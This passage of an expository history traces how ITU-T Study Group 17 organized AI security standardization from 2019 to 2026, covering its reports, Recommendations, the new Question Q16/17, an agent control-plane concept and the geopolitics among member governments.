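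SG17 proposed this structure to WTSA-20, and its work programme for 2022–2024 uses the same Question numbers. The twelve titles mention big data, the Internet of things, transport systems, distributed ledgers and quantum technology, but not AI or machine learning. The expanded Q4/17 continued the Question whose 2018 text had introduced AI as a tool for finding threats. Anyone with a proposal about AI had to fit it into an existing field or present it to Q15/17 as an emerging technology.

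### A general guide and a standard for big data

Q15/17 took up AI at its first full meeting. On 23 April 2021 its rapporteur submitted the *Proposal for new work item X.sec-ai* (ITU, 2021), on managing the security of AI. SG17 completed the work in May 2022 as XSTR-SEC-AI, which was again a Technical Report and was the group's first text on protecting AI systems in general.

ITU's *Guidelines for security management of using artificial intelligence technology* (2022) takes 20 of its 28 definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary for AI. That vocabulary defines AI as a set of methods or automated entities that build, optimize and apply a model so that a system can "compute predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for given tasks. Borrowing the terms was in line with the advice of the 2019 workshop.

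The report divides the life of an AI system into four phases and lists the threats in each:

| Phase | Examples of threats |
|---|---|
| Design and manufacturing | Poisoned or leaked training data, hidden backdoors, weak robustness |
| Deployment and application | Inputs altered to fool the model, theft of the model, recovery of private data from it |
| Maintenance and upgrading | Security problems that arise as the system continues to learn |
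| Abandonment and destruction | Personal data that survive incomplete deletion |

It then sets six objectives: legal compliance, reliable functions under human control, data security, fairness, explainable behaviour and the ability to trace incidents. The countermeasures include new departments, staff training and technical methods. For example, a competitor could send a model thousands of queries and use the answers to build a copy. The report suggests limiting how often anyone can query the model, and embedding a watermark so that the owner can recognize a stolen copy.

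XSTR-SEC-AI covers far more than the two earlier drafts, but not in much depth. Most countermeasures get a sentence or two, and the advice on managing security mostly describes what an organization "could" do. The report says little about backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, except that they are very hard to detect. A security manager could use the report as a checklist, but it gives no test for deciding whether a system is secure enough.

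The next item, X.gdsml, was again about using machine learning for defence. SG17 registered it in June 2022 under Q8/17, the Question on cloud computing and big data, with China Telecom and China Unicom as supporters. It became Recommendation X.1753 on 11 December 2025, through the traditional approval process. ITU's *Guidelines for data security using machine learning in big data infrastructure* (2025) analyses threats to data in large storage and processing systems and gives guidelines for using machine learning against them. For example, a program could learn how much data each employee normally downloads and raise an alarm when one of them copies an entire database.

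The more ambitious 2022 plan included a reference model for monitoring, analysing, warning of and responding to threats, which the final summary does not mention. The finished standard does cover the machine learning itself to some extent. The civil-society project CADE reports in *ITU standard outlines how machine learning can strengthen data security* that the standard's principles include obeying the law, keeping data reliable, avoiding unfair outcomes and enabling systems to explain their decisions.

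### Parts without a common framework

| Work item | Start | Question | Result | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR.cs-ml | September 2019 | Q5/17, then Q4/17 | Supplement 37, September 2022 | Using AI to stop spam |
| TR.sgfdm | March 2020 | Q4/17 or Q7/17 at first | Technical Report, September 2023 | Protecting data and models |
| X.sec-ai | April 2021 | Q15/17 | Technical Report, May 2022 | Protecting AI systems |
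| X.gdsml | June 2022 | Q8/17 | X.1753, December 2025 | Using AI to protect big data |

China Unicom and the proposers of the two middle items initially planned Recommendations, but their three texts ended up as informative documents. Only X.gdsml kept its planned status, and it took three and a half years. Members evidently wanted to write about AI before they were ready to standardize much.

The spam item moved to Q4/17 only because its Question merged with another, so the move is little evidence of how SG17 viewed AI. It probably did the item no harm, since Yanbin Zhang, one of the editors and the rapporteur of Q5/17, became a co-rapporteur of the enlarged Q4/17. The Korean item is better evidence of uncertainty about where AI work belonged. The heading of the proposal lists Q4/17, but the attached form lists Q7/17, the Question on secure applications. This could be a clerical slip, but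 either Question was a reasonable choice for a text about protecting the data behind AI. Q4/17 was then responsible for incubation, while Q7/17 dealt with data analytics and had one of the editors, Jae Hoon Nah of ETRI, as its rapporteur.

The distributed approach had some success, because the experts on spam and big data didn't have to wait for a general theory of AI security. But the workshop had also wanted Q2/17, on security architecture, to take charge of an overall framework, and it didn't. By January 2022 Q2/17 had produced eight new Recommendations and a Supplement, on subjects such as voice calls over 4G, virtual networks and e-commerce data, but none of them were on AI. The nearest thing to a framework, XSTR-SEC-AI, came from Q15/17.

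XSTR-SEC-AI could have connected the other texts, but there is little sign that it did. TR.sgfdm gives detailed guidance on homomorphic encryption, which XSTR-SEC-AI lists among its measures for data security. Yet the appendix on related standards in TR.sgfdm discusses nothing from SG17, only one guide from the engineering association IEEE and one ISO/IEC standard. The two reports also define "inference" differently. XSTR-SEC-AI uses the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, reasoning from known premises to conclusions. TR.sgfdm, finished 16 months later, takes its definition from a privacy standard, where the word means deducing unknown information about someone, but uses the word throughout to mean running a trained model. The principles of X.1753 resemble the objectives in XSTR-SEC-AI, but such principles are common in guidance on AI and may have come from elsewhere.

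SG17 continued to spread AI work across its Questions after WTSA-20. It assigned another report, *Security Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Technology in ICT*, to Q1/17, the Question on strategy and coordination. At least four of the twelve Questions therefore handled AI during the 2022–2024 period.

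## 2024 to 2026: from a correspondence group to a Question on AI security

SG17 took up the evaluation of AI security at its meeting of 20 February to 1 March 2024, when it began a Technical Report called TR.se-ai. The Chinese government, Alibaba, China Mobile and Soonchunhyang University in South Korea supported it. According to ITU, they reasoned that there was no unified standard or clear method for judging whether an AI system was secure, so evaluations might not be objective. ITU's liaison statement *LS/o on the proposal for a new work item* (2024) informed Study Group 13 and the ISO/IEC committees on security (SC 27) and AI (SC 42) of the work.

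The report divides evaluation into data, model and environment. For a spam filter, that might mean checking whether outsiders can add false examples to the training data, whether small changes to a message fool the model, and whether the server that runs it has known flaws. SG17 agreed the finished text in December 2025, four months later than planned.

On 2 April 2026, one of SG17's working parties accepted a new item, X.seg-AI, and the study group confirmed it in June. X.seg-AI clearly continues TR.se-ai, although ITU's *Security evaluation guidelines for Artificial Intelligence technology in ICT* (2026) names no predecessor. The new item has the same three-part framework, nearly the same summary and two of the same editors, Quanchao Liu and Yong Sun. The main difference is that X.seg-AI is meant to become a Recommendation, in early 2028.

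Work on AI security also moved between four Questions in little more than two years. SG17 accepted TR.se-ai under Q15/17, then listed it in an incubation queue under Q1/17, and finished it under Q7/17. X.seg-AI started in Q7/17 and moved to Q16/17. These moves show why some members wanted a permanent place for AI security.

### The correspondence group and its strategy

The 2024 meeting followed a workshop on generative AI that drew more than 270 people, almost four times as many as in 2019. ITU (2024) expected generative AI to strengthen defences but also to enable larger and more sophisticated attacks. SG17 then set up a correspondence group on AI security, CG-AISEC. It announced the group and the workshop's results in the same letter, which ITU lists as sent to ten other study groups, TSAG, the OECD and several standards bodies. The workshop therefore very likely prompted the group, or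 at least helped to justify it.

Xiongwei Jia of China Unicom was a convenor of CG-AISEC. Judging by its first product, ITU's *Draft CG-AISEC Deliverable* (2024), the group's main task was to survey AI security and the standards existing or in preparation. The convenors submitted this draft on "strategies and standardization landscapes" at the end of July and revised it in August. In September SG17 extended the group's term and asked Q1/17 to hold online meetings over the winter, with an AI roadmap as the first priority. The 2019 workshop had recommended such a roadmap.

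The next assembly, WTSA-24, met in New Delhi in October 2024. It made AI one of ITU-T's priorities for the next four years and adopted eight new resolutions, according to ITU's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024). In TelecomTV's *What's the point of the ITU in cybersecurity?*, SG17's chair, Arnaud Taddei, recalled that resolutions on AI were hard to launch because governments want to make sure that none of them gets too far ahead.

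The assembly's main change for SG17 was to add trust to its mandate. Taddei (2026) writes in *Industry Engagement Status by ITU-T SG17* that the group now develops standards to enhance "confidence, security and trust" in telecommunications. He thinks trustworthiness can be standardized but trust itself cannot. The assembly also told SG17 to continue its work on identity management and on verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements about a person or thing. It did not give SG17 a Question on AI, so the study group had to initiate one itself.

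In March 2025, China Unicom, the phone maker Vivo, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and South Africa's research council CSIR asked SG17 to turn the CG-AISEC draft into a Supplement. ITU's *Proposal to initiate a new work item* (2025) still had the words "strategies and standardization landscapes" in its title. SG17 accepted the proposal in April as a Technical Report, TR.AISec, and dropped "landscapes" from the title. According to ITU's *Artificial intelligence security standardization strategies* (2025), the report would present the group's results on "Security for AI" and "Security by AI". The summary omits the third area from the 2019 workshop, security from AI.

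At the same meeting, SG17 replaced CG-AISEC with CG-AISEC-STRAT, a group set up to write a strategy. Jia stayed on as a co-convenor, with Debora Comparin of the French company Thales, Naying Hu of the Chinese research institute CAICT and Jabu Mtsweni of CSIR. The group's terms of reference, in ITU's *LS/i on the establishment of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2025), called for objectives, an analysis of SG17's strengths and weaknesses, and concrete recommendations. The strategy was meant to make SG17 a "central contributor" to AI security standards. The group also had to map the work of other organizations to find a place for SG17 in it.

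TR.AISec changed accordingly. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes it as the outcome of the strategy group and doesn't mention the earlier group. In November, Taddei said that the strategy was 34 pages long and covered how to reorganize the Questions. SG17 agreed TR.AISec in December 2025 and closed the strategy group, although the group's term ran into 2026.

### Q16/17

SG17 began its meeting on 3 December 2025 with a special session on AI security. The session's chair submitted ITU's *Proposed draft Terms of Reference for the new Question* (2025) that day, and a revised version followed on 5 December. By the end of the meeting on 11 December, SG17 had agreed to create Q16/17, "Artificial intelligence (AI) security".

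TSAG adopted the text at its meeting of 26–30 January 2026. ITU began consulting the Member States on 3 February, and every reply was favourable. ITU's *TSB Circular 133* (2026) announced the approval on 27 April. SG17 also merged Q3/17, on managing information security, into Q10/17, on identity, so it still has twelve Questions.

The co-rapporteurs of Q16/17 are Jia, Oscar Avellaneda and Jae Hoon Nah, who helped to propose the report on encrypted data in 2020. The associate rapporteurs are Naying Hu, Keundug Park, Takeshi Takahashi and Marcos Tzannes.

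ITU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) security* divides the subject into four dimensions, which are close to those that SG17 sent to TSAG in 2018:

| 2018 | Q16/17 | What Q16/17 means by it |
|---|---|---|
| Security for AI | Security of AI | Protecting AI systems from poisoned models, misleading inputs and unauthorized access |
| AI in support of security solutions | Security through AI | Using AI to detect threats, respond to them and assess risks |
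| AI in support of cyberattacks | Security against AI misuse and abuse | Countering criminals and other attackers who use AI |
| AI that does "not break Security Conditions" | Security in AI-enabled applications | Managing new risks when a sector such as health care or finance adopts AI |

The first two dimensions have hardly changed. The third is slightly wider, because a criminal can misuse AI without attacking a computer, for example by imitating a relative's voice on the telephone. The fourth has changed most. The 2018 phrase probably meant that AI should not weaken the protections around it, whereas Q16/17 covers what can go wrong in a particular industry. Both versions would cover a hospital scheduling assistant that reveals one patient's appointment to another without being attacked, but the new wording is easier to turn into a standard because it specifies where experts should look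 for problems.

Q16/17 also covers the life cycle of an AI system: design, training, evaluation, deployment, operation and retirement. Each stage should have its own controls, and developers, operators, service providers and users should know who is responsible for what, especially for personal data. The 2022 report on managing AI security had a similar plan with four phases. Q16/17 separates training from evaluation, which allows for work such as X.seg-AI.

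Q16/17's most ambitious assignment is to explore an architecture for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human help. The architecture would be like OSI, the layered model of communication that Study Group 7 worked on in the 1980s, and would include an "agentic AI security and trust control plane". In a network, the control plane determines where traffic should go, and other equipment carries it there. The control plane for agents would similarly determine what they may do, and would be separate from the agents.

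Suppose a telephone company's agent requests permission to restart a router to fix a fault. The control plane could check which agent made the request, whether it has authority over that router, and what is happening at the time. It might allow the restart at night but refer the request to an engineer if the router is carrying emergency calls. ITU also mentions a "stop button" for people and the possibility of giving several agents common objectives. These are aims rather than a design. Judging whether an action is safe in context will be the hard part, and a standard for exchanging requests and permissions doesn't solve that.

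SG17 also assigns AI work to Questions other than Q16/17. Under the texts approved with Q16/17, Q7/17 covers agents in applications such as online shopping and finance. Q10/17 covers agents' identity: how to give an agent a unique identifier, tie it to an owner and revoke its permissions. Q10/17 also covers the management of AI security in organizations. SG17 therefore still spreads AI work across several Questions, as it did in 2019, but one Question now has AI security as its main subject.

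### The AI work programme

AI's share of SG17's new work grew at almost every meeting, counting the items whose titles concern AI or machine learning and, in June 2026, everything under Q16/17:

| Meeting | New work items | On AI | Question with the most AI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2024 | 54 | 5 | Q15/17 (5) |
| September 2024 | 10 | 1 | Q8/17 (1) |
| April 2025 | 40 | 11 | Q7/17 (10) |
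| December 2025 | 55 | 17 | Q7/17 (10) |
| June 2026 | 71 | 32 | Q16/17 (18) |

By the end of 2025, Q7/17 had become SG17's AI Question in practice, although its title was still "Secure application services". Creating Q16/17 mainly gave the existing AI work of Q7/17's experts its own Question.

The two reports finished in December 2025 and two of the items now in progress show who has supported the general work on AI security:

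| Work item | Question | Sponsors | Type | Status | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTR.se-AI (formerly TR.se-ai) | Q7/17 | China, Alibaba, China Mobile, Soonchunhyang University | Technical Report | Agreed December 2025 | August 2025 |
| XSTR.AIsec (formerly TR.AISec) | Q7/17 | China Unicom, Vivo, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, CSIR | Technical Report | Agreed December 2025 | Late 2025 |
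| X.seg-AI | Q16/17 | China Mobile, CAICT, Alibaba | Recommendation | Under study | Early 2028 |
| XSTR.AIsmf | Q10/17 (Q3/17 at first) | Brazil, Egypt, Malaysia | Technical Report | Under study | January 2027 |

XSTR.AIsmf is the exception, with no sponsor from China or South Korea. According to ITU's *AI security management framework* (2025), it covers how an organization should manage AI security through governance, risk assessment and controls during development, which is close to the subject of the 2022 report. The summary of XSTR.AIsmf emphasizes that AI helps attackers move faster than organizations can adapt.

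SG17's June 2026 meeting drew 410 participants from 54 countries. SG17 accepted 71 of the 78 new work items that members proposed. The 18 under Q16/17 include guidelines for systems that look up documents before they answer, requirements for autonomous agents and a report on how well language models can carry out cyberattacks. SG17 also agreed a report on security benchmarks for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build other products on.

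By the end of the meeting, ITU listed four AI drafts as "determined", the stage before approval on the traditional route:

- X.2211, on security requirements for AI systems
- X.2212, on federated learning, in which several organizations train a model together without pooling their data
- X.2213, on services that use generative AI
- X.2214, on using AI to check whether an app follows its own privacy policy

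X.2211 could become SG17's first Recommendation on protecting AI systems in general. SG17 scheduled working party meetings and an AI security workshop in Chongqing for September 2026, and a virtual plenary for October. The next full meeting is in January 2027.

### A focus group on people and agents

In June SG17 also created the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA), which ITU launched publicly in July. A focus group prepares material for standards and can include experts who are not ITU members, but its output is not a Recommendation. ITU names SG17 as FG-TIDA's parent group. The chair of the working party that includes Q10/17 submitted FG-TIDA's terms of reference, so the group is closer to SG17's identity work than to Q16/17.

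The focus group's co-chairs are Comparin of Thales, from the former strategy group, and Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant, an IT services company. The vice-chairs come from Huawei and the American company Knostic. The group will prepare common terms, reference architectures, methods for agents to find one another, and benchmarks for continuously assessing agents, according to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents*. A certificate can prove an agent's identity, such as that it belongs to a certain bank, but a customer also needs to know whether the bank authorized it to move money. ITU scheduled the first meeting for 30 November and 1 December 2026 in Paris, and the second for January 2027 in Geneva.

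### Duplication and the role of governments

Taddei is the main public advocate of this work. He is a security strategist at Broadcom, which bought his former employer, Symantec. Symantec had pressed SG17 in 2018 to consider AI. In the TelecomTV interview, Patrick Donegan of the research firm HardenStance asked why telecommunications bodies should standardize AI security when companies with little connection to that industry lead AI development. Taddei answered that operators had long used machine learning to automate their networks and were now adopting agents. That is a good reason for standards on AI in telephone networks, but a weaker one for the guidelines SG17 is also writing on foundation models in general.

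Duplication is a more immediate problem. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, had a committee on securing AI by the end of 2023, before CG-AISEC existed. ISO/IEC has SC 27 and SC 42. Taddei acknowledged that some bodies had started similar or overlapping work, and said that generative AI and then agents had arrived too quickly for them to coordinate. He said that SG17 had left "carve outs" for others, was stronger than ETSI on agents, and might write common texts with it. X.seg-AI lists ETSI, SC 27 and SC 42 as contacts, and SG17 regularly sends these bodies liaison statements, but only to inform them of its work. With 32 new AI items from a single meeting, some duplication is almost certain.

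Donegan also doubted that anyone used SG17's recent standards. In more than ten years of covering cybersecurity, he had not heard of anyone adopting X.1060, its standard for organizing a company's cyber defence centre. Taddei, the SG17 chair, who helped to write X.1060, replied that Japan used it widely and that about 30 per cent of African countries had started to adopt it. His account suggests a plausible audience for the AI texts among countries and companies that lack established practices of their own. The sponsors of XSTR.AIsmf fit that description better than the large American AI developers.

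Taddei said that at his first plenary as chair, in April 2025, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom helped China establish its AI work items "simply because they were good". The record is consistent with this. SG17 opened 11 AI items at that meeting, and in December it approved X.1753, the Chinese-backed standard on machine learning and big data, through a process that let any government block it. But helping to open a work item commits a government to little, since it can still oppose the text later.

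As an example of China returning the favour, Taddei said that it had helped Western members with STIX and TAXII, two standards for sharing information about cyber threats, after some parties objected to terms such as "threat actor" in a United Nations text. SG17 had already failed twice in 2024 to approve the standards, and it discontinued both in June 2026.

Governments have more say over these AI standards than over most ITU-T standards because all twelve Recommendations that Q16/17 opened in June 2026 are to follow the traditional approval process. China can't push a standard through against American or British opposition, but any government can hold up a useful text for political reasons. Some governments openly treat the work as a competition. South Korea's science ministry announced that SG17 had accepted 14 of its proposals in June, and *South Korea Secures Leadership in International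 Standards for AI and 6G Security*, in The Asia Business Daily, presented this as a way to secure the country's technological competitiveness.

The members who write the drafts may matter more than those who could veto them. China and South Korea supplied 68 per cent of the contributions in June 2026, down from 76 per cent in January 2019. Thales, Cognizant and Amazon have joined since Taddei became chair, and he said that Google had begun its first work items. Yet the United States made only one of 221 contributions, and Canada made six.
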